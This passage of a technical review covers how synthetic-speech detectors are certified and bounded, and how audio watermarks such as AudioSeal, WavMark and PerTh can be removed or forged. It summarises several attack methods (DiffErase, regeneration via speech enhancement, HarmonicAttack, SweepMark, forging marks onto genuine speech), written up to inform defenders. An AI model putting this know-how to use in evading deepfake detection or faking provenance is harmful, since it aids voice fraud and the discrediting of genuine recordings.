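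A certificate covers changes to the representation that the defender adds noise to. Many detectors first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, and adding noise there certifies only changes to the spectrogram's values. Park and colleagues found that this can make a result look better without making the system safer. On environmental sounds, smoothing the spectrogram certified 68.4% of clips, compared with 65.5% for smoothing the waveform, but neither radius can be converted into the other. A spectrogram usually records the logarithm of the energy, so in a nearly silent part a tiny change to the waveform can alter a value greatly.

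Processing the waveform after adding the noise can also lower certified accuracy. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveforms to the range from −1 to 1, certified accuracy on the spoken words fell from 92.3% to 80.1%. The certificate remained valid, but it applied to the network and the clipping together. The size of this drop probably does not carry over to ordinary recordings because, judging by the ratios in their results, they scaled the speech to a root-mean-square level of 1, and clipping speech that loud cuts off its peaks even without noise.

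The certificates also do not cover most of the attacks in the last two sections. The difference between a clip and a copy played 5% faster has a norm of about 18, about 770 times the radius of 0.023. Certifying a radius that large with a 99% vote would take noise 44 decibels louder than the speech. Playback through a loudspeaker delays and filters the whole waveform, and a vocoder rebuilds the clip's phase, so both can produce differences of the same order. A reworded sentence or a retrained generator produces a new recording, and the certificate for the old one does not apply to it.

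### Bounds on random changes

A defender who wants a guarantee for echo or pitch shifts can instead measure how often random echoes or pitch shifts change the detector's verdict. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PV-VASM, which needs only the detector's output probabilities. The user chooses an effect and a distribution for its settings, such as pitch shifts spread evenly between −6 and 6 semitones.

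Let *Z* be the probability that the detector gives to the correct class after a random version of the effect. The detector is wrong when *Z* is below ½. The method starts from the Chernoff bound, which holds for any negative number *t*:

P(*Z* < ½) ≤ E[exp(*t*(*Z* − ½))].

The bound holds because the exponential is never negative and is more than 1 whenever *Z* is below ½, so its average is at least the probability of an error. The method tries many values of *t* and keeps the one that gives the lowest result.

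The bound can be far above the true error rate. If *Z* is 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, the detector errs 1% of the time, but the best choice of *t* gives a bound of 17% because the few confident errors account for much of the average.

The average itself is unknown, so PV-VASM estimates it in four steps:

1. Apply the effect with *n* × *k* random settings, and run the detector on every result.
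2. Divide the results into *k* batches of *n*, and average the exponential within each batch.
3. Take the largest batch average and divide it by a safety factor *q* between 0 and 1, usually 0.9. The result, *A*, is the reported bound.
4. Calculate the chance that *A* is too low, and reject the certificate if this exceeds a chosen limit.

For the last step, let *c* be the standard deviation of the exponential divided by its mean. The chance that *A* lies below the true average is at most

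[1 + *n*(1 − *q*)²/*c*²]^(−*k*).

With 20 batches of 1,000, this is below 10⁻²⁰ if *c* is 1, but 15% if *c* is 10. A detector with erratic scores therefore needs many more samples.

The weak point is *c*, which the method estimates from the same samples with an approximation designed for normally distributed data. Suppose a detector is very confident but wrong in 0.01% of cases. A run of 20,000 samples then has a 13.5% chance of containing no errors, and in those runs PV-VASM would report an error rate below 0.001%. Kushnir and colleagues aimed for a one-in-a-million chance of such a mistake, and at that level 20,000 correct results in a row can prove only that the error rate is below about 0.07%. Their certificates for rates of 0.001% thus depend on the approximation, while those for 1% and 5% have enough samples to support them.

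### Certified shares for effects and generators

Kushnir and colleagues tested a detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, trained on a broad mixture of datasets with random audio effects. They used 300 clips from ASVspoof 5, half of them genuine, and the detector classified all 300 correctly before any processing. The table gives the percentage of clips for which the method certified an error rate below 1% or below 5%.

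| Effect, with random settings | Certified below 1% | Certified below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, cutoff 2.5–3 kHz | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Volume change, −10 to 10 dB | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Volume change, −10 to 20 dB | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| High-pass filter, cutoff 0.5–1 kHz | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Change of speed, 0.75 to 1.35 times | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| Pitch shift, up to 6 semitones | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Background noise, 15 to 30 dB quieter than the speech | 38.7 | 46.0 |
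| Recorded room responses | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Band-pass filter, narrow range of settings | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Band-pass filter, wide range of settings | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The two band-pass rows show how much the result depends on the chosen settings. A vendor could report either 95% or 1% for what most customers would consider the same effect.

The detector may rarely fail on a clip that has no certificate. The average chance that the method's bound was too low was 18% for background noise and 24% for room responses, far above the limit, so many clips may have needed more than the 6,000 or 20,000 samples they received. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell a cautious bound from a fragile detector. The low figure for rooms does at least agree with the losses that Müller and colleagues measured after real playback.

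The method also works on a speech generator. It draws random texts and voices and bounds the probability that the detector accepts the resulting speech as genuine. The table gives this bound, in per cent, before and after further training on 10% of the generator's clips.

| Generator | Clips drawn | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 130,000 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Finevoice | 5,000 | 14.5 | 7.2 |
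| ElevenLabs | 3,000 | 33.1 | 20.0 |
| F5 | 200,000 | 40.2 | 23.2 |
| Silero | 13,000 | 50.3 | 5.8 |
| CosyVoice | 20,000 | 52.4 | 26.6 |

The generators cannot be ranked by these bounds because the safety factor *q* differed between them. It was 0.5 for Silero, ElevenLabs and Finevoice, which doubles the estimate, and 0.9 for F5 and CosyVoice. For ElevenLabs after retraining, the probability that the bound was too low was up to 0.4%, thousands of times the intended limit.

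A simple count would work better here. If a defender draws 3,000 independent clips and counts how many pass, the probability that the true pass rate exceeds the observed rate by more than 4.8 percentage points is at most one in a million. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no estimate of *c*. Kushnir and colleagues' tables give the bounds without the observed rates, so readers cannot compare the two methods.

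For voice cloning, the method calculated a separate bound for each recording. With XTTS v2, whose speech was partly in the detector's training data, the bound was below 5% for 92% of the recordings. With F5, no recording had a bound below 10%, even after the detector was retrained on F5's speech.

### Why an attacker can ignore these bounds

An average-case certificate limits an attacker who draws settings at random from the certified distribution and gets only a few attempts. If each draw has at most a 1% chance of success, the chance of any success in three draws is at most 3%, but over 100 draws this limit rises to 100% and is no longer useful.

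An attacker can compute a perturbation instead of drawing one at random. In the linear example, only one of the 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible sign patterns moves the score by the full 1.28. Random sampling would never find it, but an attacker can compute it from the gradient in one step. A detector can therefore have a proven error rate below one in a million under random noise and still fail against every perturbation an attacker computes.

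The same applies to text. Kushnir and colleagues took most of their sentences from Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech. An attacker can instead have a language model choose the sentences, as Dehdashtian and colleagues did to get more fakes past their detectors. The voices and the generator stayed the same, but the distribution of sentences changed, so a bound for the original distribution does not apply to the new one. To cover such an attacker, the defender would have to bound the error for the worst sentence, which is impossible with a random sample.

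### A limit on every detector

If synthetic speech had exactly the same distribution as genuine speech, every detector would flag the two equally often. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) extends this observation to a limit on any detector's performance that depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The paper is about text, but the theorem holds for any kind of data.

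Let *H* be the distribution of genuine recordings and *M* the distribution of the fakes that an attacker sends. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that *M* and *H* assign to the same set of recordings. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The recordings that a detector flags form one such set. With α for the false-positive rate and β for the false-negative rate, this gives

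1 − β ≤ α + TV.

On a chart with α on the horizontal axis and the share of fakes caught on the vertical axis, the curve of any detector must therefore lie below the line α + TV, and also below 1. The AUC is the area under the curve, so adding up the area under these two lines gives

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.3, no detector can have an AUC above 0.755 or an EER below 35%, and none can catch more than 31% of fakes at a false-positive rate of 1%. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching more than 90% of fakes with fewer than 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89. They also show that for any *H* there is an *M* for which the AUC bound is exact.

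The inequality also implies that if a detector has an EER of *e*, TV is at least 1 − 2*e*. The 1.3% EER of *Teffic-Audio* on In-the-Wild therefore implies a TV of at least about 0.97 between that collection's genuine and fake clips. Today's fakes are still far from the limit, at least in that collection, although part of the distance may come from differences in recording rather than synthesis. A high EER doesn't prove that TV is small, because the detector may be bad. Shin and colleagues' detector did worse on speech from their altered generator but recovered after training on it, so the distributions had remained far apart.

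The argument that detection will become impossible also assumes that better generators bring *M* closer to *H*. Sadasivan and colleagues first tested this with small networks that imitated artificial text, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that TV fell as the networks grew. They then sorted the words of real and GPT-2 text into five groups, and the TV between the sequences of groups also fell as the models grew. But grouping words can only reduce TV, so the GPT-2 figures are lower limits on the true distance, and a falling lower limit is weak evidence that the distance itself falls.

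Cui and colleagues trained a vocoder against detectors, and its output moved closer to real speech as measured by the Fréchet Audio Distance. That distance compares only the averages and correlations of a network's features, so it could be zero while the total variation distance (TV) was still close to 1.

Even a large TV does not guarantee that anyone can build a good detector. The best possible detector compares the probability of a recording under *M* with its probability under *H*, and nobody knows either exactly. A generator that starts from a 64-bit random seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ recordings of a given text in a given voice. A detector with unlimited computing power could list them all, so TV would be close to 1, but no real detector could make that list. Sadasivan and colleagues extend their theorem to generators that use pseudorandom numbers.

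### Whether more speech makes detection possible

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single sample, while a defender often has many. If the samples are independent and come from the same source, the distance between the two distributions of whole collections grows with the number of samples *n*:

TV(*M*ⁿ, *H*ⁿ) ≈ 1 − exp(−*nI*),

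where *I* is the Chernoff information, a positive number that measures how easily the two distributions can be told apart. With enough samples the distance approaches 1, however close the original distributions are, unless they are identical. If the distance for one sample is *D*, the number needed for a given AUC is of the order of

(1/*D*²) · log(1/(1 − AUC)).

Leaving out an unknown constant, an AUC of 0.95 takes about 300 samples if *D* is 0.1 and about 30,000 if *D* is 0.01.

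Chakraborty and colleagues support this with experiments on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. Giving a simple classifier two independent texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing the machine's text reduced a detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to detect. In another test, the estimated AUC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word phrases. This rise may be partly an artefact, because almost every six-word phrase in 500 passages occurs only once, so even two samples from the same author would look different.

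Four seconds of speech contain about 400 frames if one starts every 10 milliseconds, but the frames are far from independent. Neighbouring frames overlap, and all of them share a speaker, a microphone and a generator. Some evidence is also largely a property of the whole recording. Loudness, for example, explained much of the rise in EER for Shin and colleagues' altered generator, but measuring it in 400 frames gives little more information than measuring it in a few.

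Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples, which adds further terms to the number required. One of them is

(1/*D*) · Σⱼ (*c*ⱼ − 1)ρⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is the number of samples in dependent group *j* and ρⱼ, from 0 to 1, is the strength of the dependence. If all the frames of a clip form one group, this term grows with the length of the clip. Again leaving out the constant, once ρ exceeds *D* the theorem demands more frames than any clip contains, however long it is. Fakes close to real speech have a small *D*, so even weak dependence is enough. The theorem does not prove that longer clips fail to help, but it gives no assurance that they do.

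Separate recordings come closer to meeting the theorem's assumption. A platform that suspects an account of posting synthetic speech can examine hundreds of the account's clips together. A bank has less audio to examine, because the fraudster decides how much synthetic speech to send and may need only one short call.

The attacker can also decide which clips to send. The theorem assumes that the samples come from the generator's own distribution *M*, but if the attacker discards suspicious clips, the remaining ones follow a different distribution. In principle, an attacker who knew the ratio *H*(*x*)/*M*(*x*) of each clip's probability under genuine speech to its probability under the generator could keep clips with a probability proportional to that ratio. If the ratio had an upper limit, the clips kept would be distributed exactly like genuine speech. Real attackers know only a detector's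 score, which is a rough substitute for the ratio, but selecting with it moves the distribution toward that of genuine speech.

### Detectors that must also tolerate noise

A detector that is less sensitive to small changes is also less able to detect small differences. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) formalized this trade-off for images in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*. They call a detector robust if adding noise of size σ to its internal representation of an image leaves the verdict unchanged with probability at least 1 − *a*.

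To measure how far apart real and fake images are, they use the Wasserstein distance *W*, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the representations of the fakes to turn their distribution into that of the real images. Noise blurs any difference smaller than itself. If two representations are *W* apart and each receives normal noise of size σ, the total variation distance between the noisy versions is

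ψ = erf(*W*/(2√2 σ)),

where the error function erf rises from 0 towards 1. Saberi and colleagues prove that a robust detector satisfies

AUC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2)/(1 − *a*) + (1 + 2*a* − 2*a*²)/(2(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is zero, this is the earlier limit with ψ in place of TV. For *a* = 1%, the AUC can reach 0.97 if the real and fake images are 2σ apart, 0.83 if they are σ apart, and 0.69 if they are σ/2 apart.

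They then trained detectors on manipulated faces, adding different amounts of noise to the internal representation. The more noise a detector tolerated, the lower its AUC. Image detectors also collapsed when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained them adversarially, which fits this pattern.

The same conflict arises for smoothed speech detectors. If a genuine recording and a fake are closer together than the sum of their certified radii, some recording lies within both radii and would need both verdicts, so one of the two original verdicts must be wrong. The better a generator copies real recordings sample by sample, the smaller the radius that a correct detector can certify. Calculating a limit for speech would require an estimate of *W*, and Saberi and colleagues experimented only on faces.

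### Genuine speakers differ too

The limits so far treat genuine speech as one distribution, but a bank receives calls from many different people, over many devices. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, studied the equivalent problem in universities, where a detector has to judge an essay without knowing how that student usually writes. If a share *w* of students write so much like a language model that the distance between their distribution and the model's is at most *D*, any detector must satisfy

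average false-positive rate ≥ *w*(1 − β − *D*).

By the inequality behind Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem, the false-positive rate for each of these students is at least 1 − β − *D*. Averaging over all students proves the result. In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of the model, so a detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays falsely flags at least 7.5% of all students.

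Garland also considers a university that insists on a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every individual student. If the student closest to the model is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays. These distances are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and the analysis covers one text at a time. A third result replaces the individual student with a group, such as people writing in a second language:

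group's false-positive rate ≥ 1 − β − TV(group, *M*).

A university can measure the left-hand side directly by running the detector on essays that members of the group are known to have written. Garland recommends doing this for each group and type of assignment, and warns against estimating TV. If a classifier cannot separate the group's essays from the model's, the distance may be small, or the classifier may be poor.

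The same reasoning applies to callers whose phones or apps process their voices heavily. Suppose that 5% of a bank's genuine calls pass through a neural codec, and that these calls are within a distance of 0.1 of the fakes the bank receives. A detector that catches 90% of those fakes must flag at least 4% of all genuine calls, or 40,000 in a million. These figures are invented, but neural compression caused a similar problem for real detectors in tests by Abdullah and colleagues. More training cannot remove a real overlap of this kind, but the bank could treat those calls separately if it knew which codec each call used.

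Garland suggests that universities collect several pieces of writing from each student, so that the detector can compare an essay with that student's earlier work. A bank with recordings of a customer's earlier calls can similarly compare a new call with them, which would reduce false alarms for customers whose ordinary speech resembles a fake. This helps less against a good clone, because the attacker's generator also works from recordings of that customer.

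## Watermarks in generated speech

The limits in the previous section are tightest when a generator leaves few traces in its speech. A watermark adds a trace on purpose, so a matching decoder can recognise the speech even when it sounds exactly like a human voice.

Watermark detection works only for generators that add a watermark. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of audio watermarking, point out that every developer would have to adopt it, which they consider hard to achieve on a large scale. Many developers also publish their models, and anyone who runs a published model can switch the watermark off. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, switched it off in six open text-to-speech systems to obtain unmarked speech for an experiment. A law requiring watermarks would not stop people who ignore it. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't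 show whether a recording is genuine or fake. A recording with a watermark is probably synthetic, unless the decoder has raised a false alarm or somebody has added the watermark to genuine speech.

### How a neural watermark works

Most recent audio watermarks consist of two neural networks that the developer trains together. The embedder takes a waveform *x* and sometimes a short message *m*, and returns a marked waveform

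*x*_w = *x* + *w*,

where *w* is the hidden signal. The decoder takes any recording and returns either its best guess at the message or a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a mark. It reports a watermark if the score, or the share of correct message bits, exceeds a threshold. The developer trains the two networks to make decoding reliable and *w* inaudible, usually with simulated noise or compression between them. Many embedders rely on masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies.

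| Watermark | Developer | How the embedder hides the signal | What the decoder returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | Meta | Adds a waveform that follows the loud parts of the spectrum | A score for every sample, which shows which parts of an edited recording carry the mark |
| WavMark | Microsoft | Uses a reversible network that also serves as the decoder | Up to 32 bits per second |
| SilentCipher | Sony | Changes the middle frequencies by less than a model of hearing says people notice | A message |
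| PerTh | Resemble AI | Puts the signal in frequency bands where a model of hearing predicts masking | A score for the presence of the mark |

Resemble AI builds PerTh into Chatterbox, its open text-to-speech system, so a good deal of marked speech is already in circulation.

### Why an operator can control false alarms

Suppose that an operator chooses a random 32-bit message, keeps it secret and embeds it in all the generator's speech. If the decoder processes an unmarked recording, it returns 32 bits that have nothing to do with the secret message, so each bit matches with probability ½. The chance that at least *k* bits match is

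Σ C(32, *i*) / 2³², summed over *i* from *k* to 32,

where C(32, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 32 bits. All 32 match about once in 4.3 billion recordings, and 28 or more match about once in 100,000. An operator who accepts 28 matches can therefore tolerate four wrong bits and would still flag only about ten of the 999,000 genuine calls in the bank example, compared with 49,950 for the detector there.

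This calculation requires no assumptions about how people speak or what phones they use, because the randomness comes from the message. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason for injecting a random key into a generator's output. A detector's false-positive rate, by contrast, can change whenever genuine speech does, for instance when a phone company adopts a new codec.

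The guarantee is an average over possible messages, so an unlucky message could resemble what the decoder returns for many ordinary recordings. An operator can test for this and choose another message. Repeated checks also multiply the risk of a false match. WavMark's decoder tries many starting points to find where a message begins. Under the 28-bit rule, a bank that looked for the marks of 50 operators at 100 starting points each could flag up to 5% of genuine calls. Reducing that rate would require more matching bits or longer messages.

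Decoders that return only a score, such as those of AudioSeal and PerTh, have no secret message to count matches against. Their false-positive rate has to be measured on genuine recordings, as it is for detectors of synthetic speech. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate on 200 unmarked clips. A bank would need a far lower rate, which 200 clips are too few to measure.

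### Removing a watermark by regenerating the speech

Wen and colleagues classified 22 watermarking schemes and tested the nine they could reproduce from public code. They used 22 types of attack in 109 configurations, including ordinary processing, playback through loudspeakers, and voice-conversion systems. The attacker had no access to the embedder or decoder. None of the nine schemes withstood every attack.

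Some of these attacks also degrade the recording. *Black-box Audio Watermark Removal via Diffusion Priors* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested five watermarks on speech, namely AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher, PerTh and Timbre. Shifting the pitch made all five undetectable, but 16 listeners rated the results 62 out of 100 on average. Adding noise also made them all undetectable, but the results scored 26. MP3 compression scored 96 but left every mark except SilentCipher almost fully detectable.

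Yao and colleagues propose DiffErase, an attack that removes watermarks while keeping the sound quality high. It uses purification, which adds noise to a clip and has a diffusion model remove it, and which was meant as a defence against adversarial perturbations. Watermarks and adversarial perturbations are both changes too small to hear, so a process that removes one can remove the other. DiffErase purifies the spectrogram of the marked clip and then rebuilds the waveform with a vocoder.

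Yao and colleagues also give a proof of why this works. If the mark has size Δ, what remains of it after the attack is at most

√ᾱ · ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ · Δ,

where √ᾱ is the weight of the clip in the noisy mixture and each ρ is the factor, below 1, by which one denoising step shrinks the remainder. The proof assumes that most of the mark consists of patterns that natural audio does not contain. A designer could try to break this assumption by shaping the mark like speech.

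AlignMark does roughly that, with an embedder that aligns the signal with the features of the speech, which allows a stronger mark. Zhong and colleagues tested it and five other marks against speech enhancement, the kind of software that removes background noise from calls. Their attacker adds noise to the marked clip, then cleans it with a public enhancement model. The table shows how often, in per cent, the decoder still found each of three marks when the added noise was 20 decibels quieter than the speech.

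| Treatment | Timbre | PerTh | AlignMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 98.5 | 86.5 | 99.5 |
| Noise, then Demucs, which filters out noise | 91.0 | 54.5 | 73.0 |
| Noise, then DeepFilterNet3, which filters out noise | 86.0 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| Noise, then SGMSE, which regenerates the spectrogram | 19.0 | 4 or less | Mostly intact |
| Noise, then UniSE, which regenerates speech from symbols | 1.5 or less | 1.5 or less | 9.5 |

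Filters that only subtract noise do not remove the stronger watermarks. Models that regenerate speech do, but only those that convert the speech into discrete symbols and build a new waveform from the symbols remove AlignMark. Zhong and colleagues report that these models also change the speaker's timbre somewhat. This could matter to a fraudster who has cloned a particular voice, but Zhong and colleagues do not measure the change with a speaker-verification system.

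### Learning what the mark looks like

An attacker can also remove the mark more selectively. *HarmonicAttack* (Li, Grishchenko and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on pairs of clips, each an original recording and a marked copy. An attacker could collect such pairs from a service that marks whatever audio its customers submit, and would need no access to the decoder. The network learns the shape of the mark and the frequencies where it is strongest. Li and colleagues trained it only on AudioSeal, but it also removed WavMark and SilentCipher, and usually AudioMarkNet, a mark meant to survive voice cloning. They suggest this is because the designers all rely on masking and so hide their signals in similar places.

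Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) present an attack in *SweepMark* that needs no watermarked examples for training. They noticed that watermarks designed to survive voice cloning tend to repeat the same pattern throughout a recording, because such watermarks cannot rely on exact timing. They added faint constant patterns to public speech recordings and trained a model to find them. A second model finds sounds that vary over time. The attack estimates both kinds of pattern in a watermarked clip, amplifies them and subtracts them from its spectrogram. On two speech collections, it succeeded every time against AudioMarkNet, while the main version of DiffErase succeeded 19% and 14% of the time.

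Kumara (2026), in *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?*, attacks watermarks without training a model. The attack uses a few pairs of recordings, with and without the watermark, to find where the mark lies, then filters it out or subtracts it. AudioSeal, for example, puts 88% of its energy into one narrow band, so removing that band makes the mark undetectable. Four watermarks that work on a learned representation of the speech, including AlignMark, remained detectable until the attack made the sound poor.

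The table compares the five attacks. ViSQOL is an automatic estimate, from 1 to 5, of how close a recording sounds to a reference.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Success | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffErase (Yao and colleagues) | The marked clip | Detection of five marks fell from 100% to 0% | ViSQOL 3.96. Listeners' average rating fell from 96 to 94 out of 100 |
| Noise at 10 decibels below the speech, then UniSE (Zhong and colleagues) | The marked clip | Detection of six marks fell to 6.5% or less | ViSQOL 3.54 |
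| SweepMark (Ding and colleagues) | The marked clip, and public speech for training | 92% and 96% on average, on two speech collections | Higher overall on automatic measures than the adaptive attacks tested alongside it |
| HarmonicAttack (Li and colleagues) | Pairs of marked and unmarked clips for training | 100% against three marks and 92% against AudioMarkNet | ViSQOL 3.9 to 4.1 |
| Matched filter or subtraction (Kumara) | A few pairs from the marking system | Detection of AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher and audiowmark fell to between 0% and 20% | ViSQOL 4.2 to 4.6, on speech, singing and other audio |

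The quality scores are only roughly comparable, since Zhong and colleagues compare the result with the speech before marking, while Yao, Li and their colleagues compare it with the marked clip. DiffErase has the best evidence on quality because people listened to the results. It did less well outside speech, where the decoder still found PerTh in 46% of music clips and 19% of environmental recordings. PerTh changes the audio four to ten times as much as the other four marks that Yao and colleagues tested, which makes it harder to remove but easier to hear.

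Keeping the decoder secret would not stop most of these attacks, because they do not query it. Refusing to mark customers' own audio would deprive Li and Kumara's attackers of their pairs only if the embedder were also secret, and the embedders of AudioSeal, WavMark and PerTh are public. An operator also cannot strengthen the mark in speech already in circulation.

A recording is still synthetic after an attacker removes its watermark, so a detector of synthetic speech may catch it. DiffErase and UniSE also pass the recording through another generator, which can add traces of its own. None of the five studies reports whether the cleaned clips evade a good detector of synthetic speech.

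### Marks on genuine speech

Somebody who wants to discredit a genuine recording can add a watermark to it. If the embedder is public, this takes one run of the program. A politician's supporters could mark an embarrassing recording and then cite the decoder's output as proof that it is fake. Keeping the embedder secret helps, unless the operator's service adds marks to recordings that customers upload. Müller and Debus also cite an attack that overwrites an existing mark with a forged one almost every time, so a forger could make one company's speech appear to come from another.

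The 32-bit calculation doesn't apply to forged recordings, because it covers only matches that occur by chance, and a forger adds the secret message deliberately. A positive result from the decoder therefore shows that the mark is present, but the operator has to establish separately who could have added it.

### Detectors that learn the watermark

Watermarks can also make ordinary detectors worse. If most of the fakes in a training collection carry a mark and the genuine speech does not, the detector can learn to recognise the mark instead of the traces of synthesis. Müller and Debus tested this by training one copy of AASIST on the original ASVspoof 2019 data and another on the same data with PerTh added to every fake. They cut the silences from the start and end of each clip because detectors can exploit these too, so error rates are higher than AASIST usually achieves. The table gives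 EERs in per cent.

| Test clips that carry a mark | Trained on unmarked fakes | Trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| None | 13.8 | 31.2 |
| Genuine speech only | 16.4 | 74.6 |
| Both | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| None (In-the-Wild) | 18.7 | 27.4 |

The detector trained on marked fakes looks almost perfect as long as the fakes in the test have marks. At a fixed threshold, it missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for a copy trained on unmarked fakes. It also flagged 58% of genuine clips to which Müller and Debus had added the mark, compared with 0.3% for the other copy. Two other kinds of detector showed the same pattern. Since the marks affected the copy trained on unmarked fakes much less, the cause must be the training data and not damage that the mark does to the sound.

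Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector on 100 genuine English clips. It flagged 4 as synthetic before they added a watermark and 13 after they added PerTh. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data included a large amount of speech marked with PerTh. The detector flagged 10 clips with SilentCipher, 7 with AudioSeal and none with WavMark. With so few clips, a difference of three or four may be chance. If the detector was reacting to PerTh, it is also odd that combining all the marks led to only 8 false alarms, fewer than PerTh alone.

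This detector caught nearly all fakes, whether or not the watermark had been removed. It had trained on far more varied data than AASIST and had evidently learned traces of synthesis as well as the watermark. A forger could therefore use the weakness to discredit genuine speech, but not to pass off a fake.

To remedy this, Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on two copies of the training data, one unmarked and one with PerTh on every clip, fake and genuine, so that the mark no longer indicated the class. The EER fell from 31.2% to 14.4% on unmarked clips, close to that of the version of AASIST trained on unmarked data, and from 27.4% to 17.4% on In-the-Wild. After retraining, adding a mark to genuine speech changed the false-positive rate by less than one percentage point. The experiment used only PerTh, so a developer would probably have to retrain the detector in this way for each new mark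 that appears in the training data.

### A proof that strong watermarks can be removed

Attacks on today's marks do not rule out a better one. Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the question with a theorem that covers every watermark meeting certain conditions. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They prove that no strong watermark exists if the attacker has two tools:

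- A quality oracle, which scores how well any output answers the original request.
- A perturbation oracle, which makes a small random change to an output. With at least some fixed probability *p*, the change does not lower the quality, and a sequence of such changes can lead from any good output to any other.

The attacker starts with the marked output and asks for a random change. If the quality has not dropped, the attacker keeps the new version, and otherwise returns to the previous version and tries again. This is a random walk among the good outputs. After enough steps, called the mixing time *t*, the probability of ending at a particular output no longer depends on where the walk began. It depends only on the two oracles and the request, which are all independent of the operator's secret key.

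The final output is therefore like one that somebody made without the key, and the decoder flags such outputs with probability at most ε, its false-positive rate. The property that protects genuine recordings from false alarms thus also protects the attacker. With about *t*/*p* changes, the attacker removes the mark with a probability of about

(1 − ε)/2.

The factor of one half appears because the basic theorem assumes that the walk can connect only outputs of at least median quality, and half the marked outputs may start below the median. If the walk also connects those outputs, the probability approaches 1 − ε.

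Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on text from the language model Llama 2. A smaller model replaced a few words at a time, and another model judged the quality. The attack lowered the average statistics for three text watermarks from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above the level for unmarked text to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to flag. GPT-4, as an independent judge, only slightly preferred the original text. The attack also removed two image watermarks, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on audio.

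### Whether the assumptions hold

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text. To check whether the walk removes all trace of the starting text, they took two answers to the same request, changed one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the changed text came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests. To check the quality oracle, they collected 795 human judgments of whether a change had made a text worse. The best automatic judge reached an F1 score of only 77.4%, and its errors would accumulate over a long walk.

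The attack removed the mark in 26% of cases on average when run on three text watermarks with seven ways of changing the text. Human reviewers found that most of the texts that lost the mark had become worse, which left 10% that had also kept their quality.

These results show that the theorem's conditions did not hold, but the attack can succeed without them, because a text can lose its mark while still being recognisably related to the original. Against one watermark, rewriting one sentence at a time removed the mark in 75% of cases, and in 49% with the quality intact, although the rewritten texts still clearly depended on the original. The averages also include methods that rarely work. With the best method for each of the three watermarks, the success rates after human review were 18%, 23% and 49%. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automatic judges could make the attack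 practical, and language models have improved considerably since their tests.

Both tools are easier to build for speech. An audio watermark lies mostly in detail that listeners do not notice, so the attacker can replace that detail without changing the words, whereas a text watermark lies in the choice of words and removing it means rewriting the message. The attacker's quality oracle can combine a speech recogniser, a comparison of voiceprints and an estimate of sound quality. For a single fraudulent sentence, the attacker can judge the quality by listening. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that good texts are isolated from one another, since a story could not turn gradually into a quite different one without becoming muddled on the way. This is a smaller problem for speech, because the attacker wants another recording of the same sentence in the same voice.

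The attacker also doesn't need a long series of edits, because DiffErase and UniSE replace the detail of the whole clip at once. Their results are better evidence about speech than either the theorem or the reply to it. A designer can make the attack harder by putting the mark into features that listeners notice, such as the harmonics of the voice, as AlignMark partly does, but then the mark may become audible.

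The theorem also matters less for speech than for text from the most capable language models. Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can remove the mark even with models much weaker than the generator that made the output. An attacker with an equally good generator would not need to remove the mark, because they could produce the output without one. Many fraudsters can already do this with good open speech generators.

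### Watermarks that outsiders cannot detect

The marks discussed so far add a signal to finished speech. Cryptographers have proposed instead replacing the random numbers that most generators start from or use to draw their symbols. If the operator supplies numbers that look random to everyone else but contain a pattern known only to the operator, the output looks ordinary. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish marked outputs from unmarked ones, even after seeing many of both.

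An undetectable watermark cannot noticeably lower the quality of speech, because a program that measured the loss could detect the mark. A detector trained on marked fakes also could not learn the mark as a shortcut, because training is an efficient program that runs without the key. However, undetectability does not stop an attacker from regenerating the speech, which requires no knowledge of the mark.

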